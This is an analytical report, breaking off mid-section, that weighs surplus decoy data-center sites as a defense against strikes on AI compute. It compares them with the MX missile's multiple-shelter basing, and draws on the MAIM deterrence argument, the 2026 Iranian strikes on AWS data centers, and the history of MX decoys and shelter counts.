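# Surplus and decoy data-center sites as protection against attack, compared with the MX missile's multiple shelters

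## Why a state might build data centers it does not fill

A state that fears missile or drone strikes on its AI computing might build surplus data-center sites, which have working power and cooling but no AI chips, so that an enemy may mistake them for data centers in use. Without them, the state has a few very large, very expensive buildings that a rival can locate by satellite. If it builds many such buildings and puts chips in only some of them, the rival can still see every one but no longer knows which to hit. The rival has to use weapons on empty buildings or risk missing the full ones. The model is the basing plan for the MX nuclear missile, under which the United States meant to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters. It cancelled the plan in 1981 before building it.

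Here, a *shell* is a data-center building without AI chips, whether or not it has power and cooling. A *filled site* is a data center that holds working AI chips. *Location uncertainty*, a phrase from missile basing, means that an attacker cannot tell which of many similar sites hold the real target.

A search found no proposals for decoy or surplus data centers, so the idea seems not to have been put forward in print. Communications of the ACM describes decoys in computer security, but these are fake servers and networks ("honeypots") that draw in an intruder, raise an alert and spare the real machines, and they require no new buildings. The idea of surplus sites is therefore an extrapolation from missile basing, with no official design or budget to test. Anyone judging it has to work from the record of MX, how data centers are built, and what attackers have actually done.

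### What an AI data center consists of

Data centers look like nondescript warehouses from the outside, according to an article from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. They contain rows of racks, the cabinets that hold the computers. In an AI data center, most of the computing happens on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Electricity comes from the grid or an on-site power station, and batteries and backup generators take over when that supply fails. Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat in the chips, so the cooling plant must remove heat about as fast as the site draws power.

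A rack of conventional processors needs five to fifteen kilowatts of power, while a rack of AI chips can need over a hundred, according to the Modern War Institute. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, which summarizes a model by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, reports that racks above a hundred kilowatts need liquid cooling because air cannot cool them enough. Older data centers cannot run such equipment without being rebuilt, so a state could not simply relabel its old server halls as AI sites and expect a well-informed rival to believe it.

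The last part is the network. Fiber connects the site to the outside world, and a much denser set of links connects the chips to each other, because a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) spreads one job over all of them and they constantly exchange results. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes that large training runs work best when the chips sit close together. This is a large part of why the buildings are so big and so few.

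Builders can finish a data center's structure, electrical gear and cooling before installing any chips, and the whole proposal depends on this. A recent example is the new AI campus that Khazna Data Centers is building near Abu Dhabi. Khazna's Greg Jasmin said in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that within about a year of the project's announcement, workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and set equipment on the roofs, while installation continued inside. Khazna meant to fill those buildings, but a satellite photograph taken then would have shown their exteriors and rooftop equipment, not whether they held chips.

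The usual measure of a data center's size is the power it draws when running, in megawatts (millions of watts). A traditional data center typically draws 20 megawatts, which the Modern War Institute equates to the demand of 15,000 to 20,000 American homes. At that ratio, a gigawatt, or a thousand megawatts, equals the demand of 750,000 to a million homes.

Project Rainier, the Anthropic and Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is a fair example of a large site today. The Maryland and Sandia researchers estimate that it draws 751 megawatts, about as much as 560,000 to 750,000 homes. They estimate that it runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, which works out to roughly 1.6 kilowatts per processor. They estimate that the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, draws 295 megawatts.

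Such loads are large relative to a small country's total electricity use. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) used about 173 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, of which data centers took about 3. A single gigawatt of AI computing, running at full power for a year, would use nearly three times as much as all those data centers did, and the full five-gigawatt campus would raise national consumption by a quarter. According to The National, no country has that much capacity idle. A state that wanted working power at several sites where it planned to install no chips would face the same limit.

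### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will attack each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a state racing to build AI far better than humans at nearly everything could lose control of it, which would endanger everybody, or keep control and perhaps gain a weapon that nobody else can counter. Both outcomes threaten a rival's survival, so the rival will act to stop the project. Since sabotage is fairly easy, the racing state should expect to lose its project before completing it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes the situation among the great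 powers.

The attacks form a ladder:

- Espionage comes first: reading developers' messages, getting into their phones and facilities.
- Covert sabotage follows. An insider tampers with the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished AI disappoints.
- Overt cyberattacks hit the cooling systems or the nearby power plants, and the victim can see that somebody did it.
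- Kinetic attacks, meaning physical ones, destroy the data centers or their power plants.
- At the top are broader hostilities, including threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect less escalatory measures to be enough and call kinetic attacks "likely unnecessary". Their strategy still depends on a credible threat of physical attack, and they make two claims about that threat that matter for surplus sites.

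One premise is that above-ground data centers "cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles", which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The paper asserts this in half a sentence and examines no particular defensive system. The claim is plausible when a great power is attacking a handful of known buildings, since a single missile getting through may be enough, but the paper does not demonstrate it.

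The paper's other claim is that building underground will not solve the defender's problem. It estimates that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as a standard one, which adds several years, and raises total spending to several hundred billion dollars, some of it diverted from the chips themselves. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer under rock is a hard engineering problem. If the project later needs ten times as many chips, the cavern will not have room for them. A rival can sabotage the site during construction, and insiders and hackers can still get in afterwards. The paper shows no calculation for the cost or the delay, so both figures are best read as informed guesses, though it is hard to dispute that building underground is slower and more expensive.

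The deterrence chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, does not discuss decoys, a gap that surplus sites would try to exploit. Empty buildings would leave the filled sites as fragile as before but make it harder for an attacker to choose the right target. They would protect against physical attack and little else. A hacker can corrupt a training run without knowing which building houses it, and a spy who learns which buildings hold chips would defeat the scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably not welcome surplus sites, because they want states to stay vulnerable on purpose, with formal understandings against fortifying data centers and inspections to tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. Whether concealment would undermine mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the deterrence arrangement they describe, remains an open question.

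### The Gulf strikes of 2026

About a year after that paper, a state attacked data centers, though not in the circumstances the paper described. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. Iran targeted two data centers in the UAE run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, on March 1 according to Help Net Security. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was also damaged, and Amazon logged the first faults there early on March 2. The Intercept (2026) called it the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, in The Nation (Thailand), repeats a narrower claim from Reuters that this was the first known case of military action disrupting a data center run by a major American technology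 company.

Accounts differ on how the Bahrain site was damaged. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the think tank CSIS, says Iran struck it as it struck the others, while Help Net Security attributes the damage to debris from a downed drone. Amazon's statement, preserved in Pingoru's copy of the company's status page, *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), supports neither version. The March 3 entry says two UAE facilities were "directly struck" and, in Bahrain, a drone strike occurred "in close proximity" to a facility. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) and AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) follow Amazon's account. This report also uses that account, which means that a near miss was enough to knock out a site's power.

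The strikes damaged the structures and cut the electricity, and in some places water from fire suppression caused more damage. Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centers far enough apart that one can fail while the others keep running. The drones badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, and banks and payment platforms lost service. AP's description of the disruption in the first days as localized and limited now looks too optimistic. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in September Amazon gave up on recovering the data held only in one of the UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline.

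Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The strikes show that a state will attack data centers and that drones can seriously damage them, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had hypersonic missiles in mind. They do not test MAIM, because the targets were ordinary cloud data centers in a regional war and nobody was trying to stop a race to superintelligence.

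On March 11 a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, disrupting salary payments to Iranian forces. The same day, an IRGC-affiliated outlet published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The Modern War Institute says that an attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai about a month after the Amazon strikes, but Reuters and The National do not mention this in their accounts of the damage.

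The IRGC then threatened Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt, $30 billion first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, which the Emirati firm G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and others. In a video that Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) dates to April 3, it threatened the site with "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). TechSpot reports that the video zooms in on a seemingly empty patch of Google Maps, displays a caption claiming that nothing stays hidden "though hidden by Google", and then shows a night-vision view of the data center. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Its location was not publicly known, but two people confirmed it to Reuters for *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian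 attacks, sources say* (2026). Iran did not carry out the threat, but in October a former IRGC commander again warned that AI facilities in the region could become targets if the war resumed.

An out-of-date or blurred map is not much of a disguise, so the video supports only limited conclusions. Still, probably no one could keep a building site of this size secret from a hostile state for long. A state that builds surplus sites accepts this. It assumes the enemy may have a complete list of addresses, and tries to hide only what each building contains.

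### The other ways to protect a data center

Six anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Reuters in September that the UAE authorities were revising their plans for the five-gigawatt campus, and four of them said it would likely become a network of data centers around the country. Officials were also considering air defenses and underground construction, with the most sensitive facilities possibly inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to final, and G42 said that work was progressing as planned. The UAE's ambassador in Washington had promised on the record in May to "harden what needs hardening", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). None of these reports mentions empty buildings.

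Hardening a site with blast-resistant concrete and duplicate power and cooling helps it survive a near miss like the one in Bahrain, but probably not a direct hit from a heavy missile. Burial puts rock between the chips and the warhead, but takes the years and money that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Active defense uses interceptors and jamming to stop the weapon before it arrives, and has to succeed nearly every time. Dispersal spreads the chips over many smaller sites so that each hit destroys less, but every site then needs its own grid connection, backup generation and cooling, and splitting the clusters can slow down training. Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger, who teaches internet governance at Oxford, made a similar point about ordinary data centers, telling Rest of World that many small ones are more resilient but harder to build and more expensive to maintain.

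Amazon's experience suggests a further weakness in dispersal. The company had already spread its machines over separate zones, and it does not usually disclose how many data centers it runs, yet the drones still reached two of its three zones in the UAE. Dispersal gives limited protection when every building is a real target and the enemy can find them all. With surplus sites, a state would keep its chips in a few large clusters, where training works best, and put extra buildings around them. It would pay for additional grid connections and cooling much as it would under dispersal, and the protection would last only until the enemy could tell the buildings apart.

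## How the MX multiple-shelter system was meant to hide missiles

In the late 1970s the United States kept 1,054 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land, each in an underground silo of reinforced concrete. A silo cannot move, so its safety depended on withstanding all but very close explosions, and by the end of the decade Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to land that close. A single missile can carry ten or more nuclear warheads, each aimed independently, and the Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) warned that the Soviet Union could soon fire two warheads at every silo and still have many thousands left. In *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a Congressional Budget Office paper, Soule and Davison (1979) expected the Soviet Union to be able to destroy more than 90 percent of the land-based force by the early to middle 1980s.

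The MX, short for "missile experimental", was a new missile with ten warheads, which would have made it a very attractive target in an ordinary silo. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, estimated in its 1981 review of the MX plans that the Soviets could destroy one such missile, and its ten warheads, with at most two of their own. Multiple protective shelters (MPS) were meant to reverse that advantage. If a missile is in one of 23 similar shelters and the attacker cannot tell which, the attacker needs 23 warheads to be sure of destroying the same ten, even if all 23 work perfectly.

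President Carter announced full-scale development of the MX on September 7, 1979. In footage shown in Bill Moyers Journal's *The MX Debate*, he calls the system survivable, verifiable and affordable. The Department of Defense compared thirty ways of basing missiles, including airships and pools of dyed water, and found no negative features in the multiple-shelter (MPS) plan. The department was publicly defending a choice already made, so its description of the design is more useful than its verdict.

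### Shelters, clusters and decoys

The Air Force planned to build the 4,600 shelters in the desert valleys of Nevada and Utah, in 200 clusters of 23. Each cluster would have one missile, one very large transporter truck and one maintenance building. Earth banks between the cluster's roads and the main roads would keep the truck, and therefore the missile, inside the cluster.

The design placed neighboring shelters about a mile apart so that one warhead could destroy at most one of them. Each shelter had to survive a hit on its neighbor, but not a direct hit. Engineers could achieve this with strong shelters close together or weaker ones further apart. Weaker shelters saved concrete, but the wider spacing needed more road and buried cable, so they looked for the cheapest combination. The Department of Defense gives the design strength as 600 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, well below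 that of a silo.

Each shelter was a steel-lined concrete tube about 170 feet long, covered by five feet of earth, with a blast door at one end and a fence enclosing 2.5 acres around it. The missile lay on its side. According to *The MX/Peacekeeper and SICBM* (Sevin, 2019), upright shelters would have been stronger and slightly cheaper, but crews could move a missile between horizontal ones much faster, and removable plugs in the roof would let the Soviets check the number of missiles by satellite.

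Each missile traveled with its own support equipment to keep the shelters cheap. It came in a canister joined to a launcher, which held the machinery for raising the missile, controlling it and keeping it at the right temperature. The whole assembly weighed about 500,000 pounds. Soule and Davison, who studied an earlier version with upright shelters, report that one set of support equipment cost about $4.6 million and that installing a set in each of 5,500 shelters might have cost more than $20 billion. Surplus data-center sites would not offer this saving, because operators cannot truck a substation and a cooling plant from one building to the next.

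The other 22 shelters in a cluster each held a decoy called a mass simulator. This was a reinforced concrete arch, 155 feet long like the launcher, with the same weight, center of gravity and external magnetic properties. It had its own running gear so that the transporter could pick it up and put it down exactly as it would a missile.

### Moving a missile

Crews would put a simulator in every shelter as they finished it. When a missile arrived, the cluster's transporter would take it round the shelters, exchange it for the simulator at one of them and pretend to do so at the other 22. Then nothing would happen for months, until the missile needed repair. The accounts by the Department of Defense and OTA together imply the following sequence for fetching a missile and putting it back:

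1. The transporter leaves the maintenance building with a simulator in its closed cargo bay, which has room for two loads.
2. It parks at the first shelter, and an electrically powered roller system draws out whatever is inside. If that is a simulator, the crew puts one of the two simulators back. If it is the missile, the crew keeps it aboard and leaves the simulator in its place.
3. The transporter drives on and repeats the exchange, real or pretended, until it has visited all 23 shelters.
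4. It returns to the maintenance building with the missile, having left a simulator in every shelter.
5. After the repair it makes the round again. This time it leaves the missile at one shelter, goes through the same motions at the other 22 and comes home with a simulator.

This routine depended on the missile and the simulator weighing the same. The transporter weighed 1.1 million pounds empty and either load weighed 500,000 pounds, so it always weighed 1.6 million pounds between stops. The routine also implies that a cluster needed 23 simulators rather than 22, since one had to ride in the transporter or fill the shelter that the missile had left.

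In an Air Force timeline reproduced by OTA, an urgent relocation takes 540 minutes (9 hours), with 402 minutes spent driving and 138 at the shelters, or six minutes per stop. Each cluster had its own transporter, so moving every missile in the system would take 9 to 12 hours. OTA thought such an order unlikely because it would leave the whole force outside its shelters at once.

The missiles would therefore stay still nearly all the time. The Department of Defense said, "Most of the time, nothing is happening." Soule and Davison expected the missiles to move only a few times a year, when they needed repairs anyway, because frequent movement would raise operating costs and good decoys would make it unnecessary.

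An extra reshuffle of the missiles could restore secrecy after some kinds of breach. It would make a list of locations that Soviet agents had spent months compiling out of date, but it would not help for long against a new sensor that could find the missiles within hours. The Air Force also considered keeping some missiles on the road, ready to dash to the nearest shelter in just under six minutes when a warning came. OTA regarded this as a hedge at best, because Soviet reconnaissance might be able to follow the transporter, and after the dash the truck would be standing beside the occupied shelter.

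### How many shelters

Suppose the attacker has W warheads and the defender has S shelters, that W is no greater than S, and that the attacker fires each warhead at a different shelter. Let p be the chance that a warhead destroys its target. The attack then destroys pW shelters on average. An attacker with no idea where the missiles are will destroy the same share of missiles as of shelters, so the share of missiles that survives is

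1 − pW/S

In OTA's example, an attack with 4,000 warheads and p = 0.85 destroys 4,000 × 0.85 = 3,400 shelters. For half the missiles to survive, those 3,400 must be half of all the shelters, so the defender needs 6,800. This total does not depend on the number of missiles, so adding missiles without adding shelters increases the number that survive but not the share.

The chance p combines the attacking missile's reliability, which OTA puts between 0.8 and 1, with the chance that a working warhead lands close enough to destroy the shelter. In OTA's example, a one-megaton warhead lands within 1,800 feet of its target half the time. Its explosion produces a pressure of 600 pounds per square inch at that distance, so it destroys a shelter of exactly that strength half the time. Soviet missiles were already so much more accurate that a working warhead was almost certain to destroy such a shelter,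 which made p roughly equal to the missile's reliability. Soule and Davison count this as an advantage of the scheme, because further improvements in accuracy or explosive power, which the Soviet Union had greatly emphasized, would hardly change the result. The attacker would benefit much only from having more warheads or knowing where the missiles were.

OTA compares the planned 4,600 shelters with a threat of about 3,000 accurate Soviet warheads. If each warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying a shelter, the attack would destroy 2,550 shelters and leave 45 percent standing, so about 89 of the 200 missiles would survive. The Soviet Union could build many more than 3,000 warheads if it chose.

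If W exceeds S, the attacker can fire at some shelters twice, but the second round is much less efficient. In OTA's example, 6,800 warheads fired at 6,800 shelters leave 1,020 standing, or 15 percent. An attacker who doesn't know which shelters survived has to target all 6,800 again, and wastes most of the second round on shelters already destroyed. Each second-round warhead destroys 0.1275 of a shelter on average (15 percent of 0.85), and the first explosions may disable some of these warheads before they detonate.

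Soule and Davison made a fuller calculation for 310 missiles in 5,500 upright shelters. They started with 5,928 Soviet warheads and assigned two to each of the remaining American silos, 1,488 in all, which left 4,440 for the shelters. If 85 percent of those worked and 98 percent of the working ones destroyed their targets, the attack would destroy about 3,700 shelters. The other 1,800 would hold about 100 missiles with 1,000 warheads. The figure of 100 missiles is an average, but they put the chance of fewer than 80 surviving at only 10 percent.

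They also found that a half-built system would protect very little. Against the same Soviet force, the first 2,500 shelters and their share of the missiles would preserve only about 150 American warheads, because the attacker could hit every shelter once and many of them twice. The benefit rises steeply only when there are more shelters than the attacker can destroy. A system that preserved 500 warheads would cost $30.9 billion in 1980 dollars, and one that preserved 2,000 would cost $40.7 billion.

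### What could give a missile away

All of this assumes that the attacker has to guess where the missiles are. If the Soviet Union learned where every missile was, it could attack the system with as few as 200 warheads. The Air Force called keeping the locations secret "preservation of location uncertainty", or PLU. A signature is anything observable that helps tell a missile from a decoy. OTA divides signatures into three classes: physical, operational and internal information.

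The missile and its equipment had scores of physical signatures, including weight, heat and magnetism. A sensor near a shelter or transporter could pick them up, and some were detectable from hundreds of miles away.

Operational signatures come from the way people work. Crews had to follow the same steps, take the same amount of time and use the same equipment whether they were handling a missile or a block of concrete. Soule and Davison add that repair crews would have to visit decoy shelters and pretend to make repairs. An operator who knew which shelter held the missile had to avoid revealing it through his behavior or his conversations with colleagues.

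Internal information is OTA's term for what an observer can infer by piecing many observations together. The cluster layout made some inferences easy. Soule and Davison point out that an observer who knows a group of shelters contains one missile, and finds it, also knows that the others are empty. Ruling out 12 of the 23 shelters in a cluster raises the chance that each remaining shelter holds the missile from 1 in 23 to 1 in 11.

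OTA's public list of physical signatures has ten entries and gives no range for several of them. OTA put its more detailed analysis in a classified annex.

| Signature | Where it comes from | Range | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the ground | Vibration from the moving load; slight tilting of the ground beneath it | Miles for vibration; tilt fades faster | Decoy of equal weight |
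| Heat | Fans, heaters and other electrical equipment | Not given | Insulation; dummy loads in decoy shelters |
| Sound | Cooling fans; loading and unloading | Not given | Recordings played at decoy shelters |
| Appearance in transit | Sway on corners, tire shape, exhaust smoke | From binocular range to high-flying aircraft | Decoy with equal weight and similar vibration |
| Chemicals | Traces of propellant, coolant and plasticizers, up to one part per million | Not given; methods include lasers and on-site samples | Imitation emissions |
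| Radiation | Gamma rays and neutrons from the warheads | Not given | Shielding |
| Radar | Metal equipment; the way a loaded transporter vibrates | Possibly several hundred miles for the transporter | Heavy decoy; steel and earth around the shelter |
| Gravity | The mass of the missile | Several hundred feet | Decoy of equal mass |
| Magnetism | Metal in the launching equipment | Fades with the cube of distance | Decoy with matching magnetic metal |
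| Electrical and radio emissions | Normal operation; changes in current | Not given | Dummy loads; buried cable instead of radio |

How an enemy could exploit a signature depended on the range at which it could be detected. If a satellite could detect it, fences and patrols would not help and the whole force might be exposed. A signature detectable from several miles away would be nearly as bad, because the Soviet Union would need few sensors and guards could not search so large an area. To exploit a short-range signature, the Soviet Union would have to hide thousands of sensors near the shelters. But the decoys would also have to be better, because the magnetic signature is more than a million times as strong at 100 feet as at two miles, and a close sensor can detect how the metal is arranged as well as how much there is.

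Imitating the electricity use of a shelter with a missile looks like one of the easier problems. At full operating power a shelter drew only 10 to 20 kilowatts, about as much as a rack or two of ordinary servers. A dummy load, which uses electricity only to imitate real equipment, could draw the same amount in a decoy shelter. Doing this in all 4,400 decoy shelters would take 44 to 88 megawatts, less than a third of the estimated draw of the single AI data center at Abilene. Communications also had to be imitated, so Soule and Davison wanted decoy shelters to contact the launch control centers at random times, as if a missile were reporting a fault.

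### Removing, hiding and copying signatures

The Air Force's first choice for dealing with a physical signature was to eliminate it through design. For instance, replacing an iron part with a nonmagnetic one would leave less magnetism to hide. Soule and Davison also mention that keeping the missile's guidance system dormant would reduce its heat.

The next step was to shield any remaining signature. Heavy material blocks gamma rays, and insulation holds in heat. If shielding was not enough, engineers might mask the signature with a larger, possibly random signal of the same kind, so that an observer would struggle to distinguish the missile's signal.

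The last resort was to simulate the signature with a decoy. There was little alternative for weight, since nobody could design away or shield 500,000 pounds. The mass simulator reproduced every signature that depends on total weight, but other signatures needed separate imitations. The version that Soule and Davison describe had generators of heat and noise in the decoys, chemicals to fool sensors looking for rocket fuel, and nuclear material in the transporters to fool sensors looking for warheads.

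Simulation is the most demanding of the four methods because every decoy has to stay convincing for as long as the system operates. According to OTA, making the decoys differ from one another at random would ease this demand. An observer who noticed a difference between two shelters would then learn little from it, because two decoys might differ just as much. Soule and Davison priced the system at $34.7 billion, including more than $900 million, or under 3 percent, for countermeasures. That would have been a low price if the countermeasures worked, but it was an estimate for equipment that nobody had yet tested at full scale.

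### The transporter problem

A missile in a shelter was surrounded by concrete, steel and earth, and a fence kept people away. But every missile had to travel by road over open ground, where it had only the walls of the transporter around it and its movement produced vibration, sway and exhaust.

The ground was open because President Carter had chosen "point security" in 1979. Guards would keep the public out of the fenced sites, less than 35 square miles in all, and leave the rest of a deployment area of 12,000 to 15,000 square miles open to ranchers, miners and campers. The alternative, "area security", would have closed the clusters entirely, and the Air Force considered it infeasible and unnecessary. Under point security, a Soviet agent could drive along the cluster roads, park a van beside one or bury a sensor in the roadway. Mineral prospecting would have made good cover, because geologists'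 instruments measure some of the same chemical, electrical and magnetic properties that might give away a missile.

OTA shows that a single road sensor could cut the search for a missile roughly in half without examining any shelters. The shelters in a cluster lay more or less along a line. Suppose a sensor at the midpoint can detect whether a passing transporter holds a missile or a simulator. If the transporter sets out from one end with the missile and still has it at the midpoint, the missile will end up in the far half. If it is carrying a simulator by then, the missile is already in the near half.

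Putting one such sensor in each cluster would take 200 sensors, while watching the shelters themselves would take thousands. Those 200 would reduce the number of possible targets from 4,600 to about 2,300. An attacker with 3,000 warheads could then hit every possible target once and have 700 warheads left for a second round. By OTA's method, and ignoring any warheads that disable each other, about 11 percent of the missiles (22) would survive instead of 45 percent (89). Three evenly spaced sensors per cluster would narrow each search to about six shelters, and 3,000 warheads could then hit every possible target twice.

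The Air Force's main answer was to make a transporter carrying a simulator behave just like one carrying a missile. It also planned to watch the clusters with about 2,300 small radars, and to have 20 two-man patrols and helicopters that could reach an alarm within 30 minutes. OTA thought guards would have to search the roads constantly for buried sensors, and the clusters had about 6,200 miles of road. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, recommended that the Secretary of Defense tell Congress how the Air Force would enforce its secrecy measures and what new laws, if any, they required.

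## Why confidence in the MX hiding scheme stayed low

Confidence in the multiple-shelter plan was already low when President Reagan cancelled it on October 2, 1981, with the decoys and the transporter still under development. The concealment might fail without the Air Force noticing, and nobody had tested the decoys at full scale. The Soviet Union could build more warheads than the United States had shelters. The plan also had political opponents, including the new president.

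### A failure that nobody would notice

The United States knew its silos were becoming vulnerable because it could track the improving accuracy of Soviet missiles, but a failure of concealment might give no such warning. If the Soviet Union had learned to tell a missile from a decoy, it would have had strong reason to keep that secret, and the shelters in Nevada and Utah would have looked the same as before. OTA's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) says such a breach would likely be "a silent event". It also warns that a single signature the Air Force failed to hide could endanger the whole force if the Soviets could observe it.

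Hiding dozens of signatures at once is much harder than hiding any one of them, so countermeasures that each look excellent can still give mediocre protection together. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 60 signatures and the Air Force has a 99 percent chance of hiding each. If the chances are independent, the probability of hiding all 60 is about 55 percent. The real chances would not be independent, since one heavy decoy hides several signatures, and nobody knew the true odds.

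OTA thought most of the force would still be safe if Soviet agents identified the contents of a few shelters, or even located several missiles. It also expected the Air Force's own monitoring staff to notice weaknesses sooner than an outsider would. According to *The MX Basing Debate* (Medalia 1981), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, supporters of the plan wanted a permanent team of experts to keep trying to work out which shelters held missiles. The team would have better information than the Soviets could expect to get, and the Air Force would fix any weaknesses it found.

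This precaution is sensible and probably the best answer available, but it cannot settle the matter, because a team that finds nothing may have overlooked the method the enemy is using. OTA thought doubts might linger even after successful tests, and that confidence was partly "a state of mind".

The attacker would have doubts too. According to Medalia, supporters argued that even if the Soviets believed they had located the missiles, they would not dare to attack only those shelters, because of the consequences of being wrong. OTA agrees that relying on such a discovery might involve considerable risk. The size of that risk depends on how many spare warheads the attacker has, which the sizing rule from the previous section can show.

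Suppose the Soviets have 3,000 warheads, each with an 85 percent chance of destroying its target, and a list of 200 shelters that they believe hold the 200 American missiles. If they fire only at the listed shelters, with two warheads at each, they use just 400 warheads. If the list is right about 180 missiles, about 24 survive. If it is entirely wrong, perhaps because the Americans planted the clue it was based on, all 200 survive and the attack is a catastrophe for the Soviets.

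But the Soviets could also fire the other 2,600 warheads at the remaining 4,400 shelters. If the list is right about 180 missiles, about 14 would survive. If it is entirely wrong, about 100 would survive, compared with 89 if the Soviets had ignored the list and spread all 3,000 warheads evenly. A well-armed attacker would therefore lose fairly little by trusting a bad list. The supporters' argument is strong against an attacker trying to save warheads and much weaker against one with thousands to use. Even so, 14 missiles could carry 140 warheads, and the United States could also retaliate with submarines and bombers.

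### Decoys that nobody had tested

OTA called the preservation of location uncertainty (PLU) "the equivalent of a new technology". Its methods rested on well-understood physics, but until shortly before OTA's review there had been no research and development program for it. No one had run full-scale field tests to check the design's many assumptions. Small construction details could change a signature, so analysis on paper could not show whether a decoy would be convincing.

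OTA found that the nearest comparison, the search for submarines, did not help much. Both tasks involve picking out a faint signal, sometimes a magnetic one, but a submarine hunter has to distinguish a submarine from background noise, not from decoys. The surroundings also differ, and a spy in Nevada could get much closer to a shelter than a hunter usually gets to a submarine.

One of two earlier MX designs that had run into problems would have moved the missile along a concrete tunnel buried five feet down. The missile would have been hidden from view, but its motion would have been easy to detect, so the tunnels would also have needed moving decoys, and the cost became an obstacle.

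The other was the design the Air Force took into full-scale development in September 1979, the month of President Carter's announcement. The missile stayed on its own vehicle inside the shelter, and on warning of an attack the vehicle could drive to a different shelter before the warheads arrived. Any decoy had to fit in a shelter sized for this vehicle and leave room for the vehicle to drive in. The Air Force studied several decoys, but none matched the missile well. One consisted of two long rods, which would have vibrated differently from the missile when the transporter moved them. OTA found the Air Force's reasoning plausible based on the numbers.

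By the spring of 1980 the Air Force had switched to the design with a separate transporter and a concrete decoy of the right weight. The change made convincing decoys more feasible, but the missile could no longer drive itself to another shelter if its location became known. The plan therefore depended more heavily on decoys that existed only as designs.

This history partly supports both sides. The Air Force found the flaw by analysis, before pouring any concrete, and OTA considered its later program comprehensive and realistic. But the government had publicly committed to a system for which it had no adequate decoy, and OTA thought the Air Force might have underestimated the problem earlier.

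The Air Force planned small-scale signature tests until the spring of 1982 and full-scale tests from late 1982 through 1983. It also planned to start construction in the deployment area during 1983, before the full-scale tests were over. The schedule was already slipping in April 1981, when the Department of Defense missed a date for approving prototype parts with long delivery times. OTA estimated that the decoys would cost $2.3 billion, about 6 percent of the system's acquisition cost, but called that figure highly uncertain because the design was unfinished.

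OTA knew of no physical reason why the missiles could not be hidden, but it concluded that nobody could say whether the program would succeed until full-scale hardware existed and the Air Force had tested it for every signature. The lack of tests was a good reason to withhold confidence, but it was not evidence that the decoys would fail. It was also the easiest of the four problems to fix, since a few prototypes and two years of measurements would have answered much of the question.

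### More warheads than shelters

Even if the decoys had worked perfectly, the plan could have failed if the Soviet Union had enough warheads to attack every shelter. The Air Force had sized the system for about 3,000 accurate warheads, assuming that arms control would limit the Soviet total and that the Soviets would not make an all-out effort to overwhelm the shelters.

OTA dropped both assumptions and extended the trends of the 1970s. It projected that the Soviets could have 6,000 to 7,000 warheads available to attack the MX by 1990 and 11,000 to 12,000 by 1995, not counting about 3,000 for Minuteman silos and other military targets. OTA thought this growth would take no more effort than the Soviets had put into their land-based missiles in the 1970s. They could, for example, replace the warheads on existing large missiles with a greater number of smaller ones.

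With 7,000 warheads, the Soviets could fire one at each of the 4,600 shelters and have 2,400 left. The first round would leave 15 percent of the shelters standing, or 690. The second round, spread blindly over all the shelters as in OTA's earlier example, would destroy

2,400 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 306 shelters

and leave 384, or 8.3 percent of the total. About 17 of the 200 missiles would survive, compared with 89 after an attack by 3,000 warheads. Against 12,000 warheads the number falls to about two. (As before, the calculation ignores any warheads that disable each other.)

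OTA worked out how large the system would have to be for 100 missiles to survive. With one missile for every 23 shelters, 100 surviving missiles means 2,300 surviving shelters. The United States would need those 2,300 plus as many as the attack destroyed, which is 0.85 for each Soviet warhead:

shelters needed = 2,300 + 0.85 × Soviet warheads

This gives 8,250 shelters for 7,000 warheads and 12,500 shelters for 12,000 warheads. OTA estimated the costs below in 1980 dollars. The acquisition cost covers development, equipment and construction, and the life-cycle cost adds operation until 2000.

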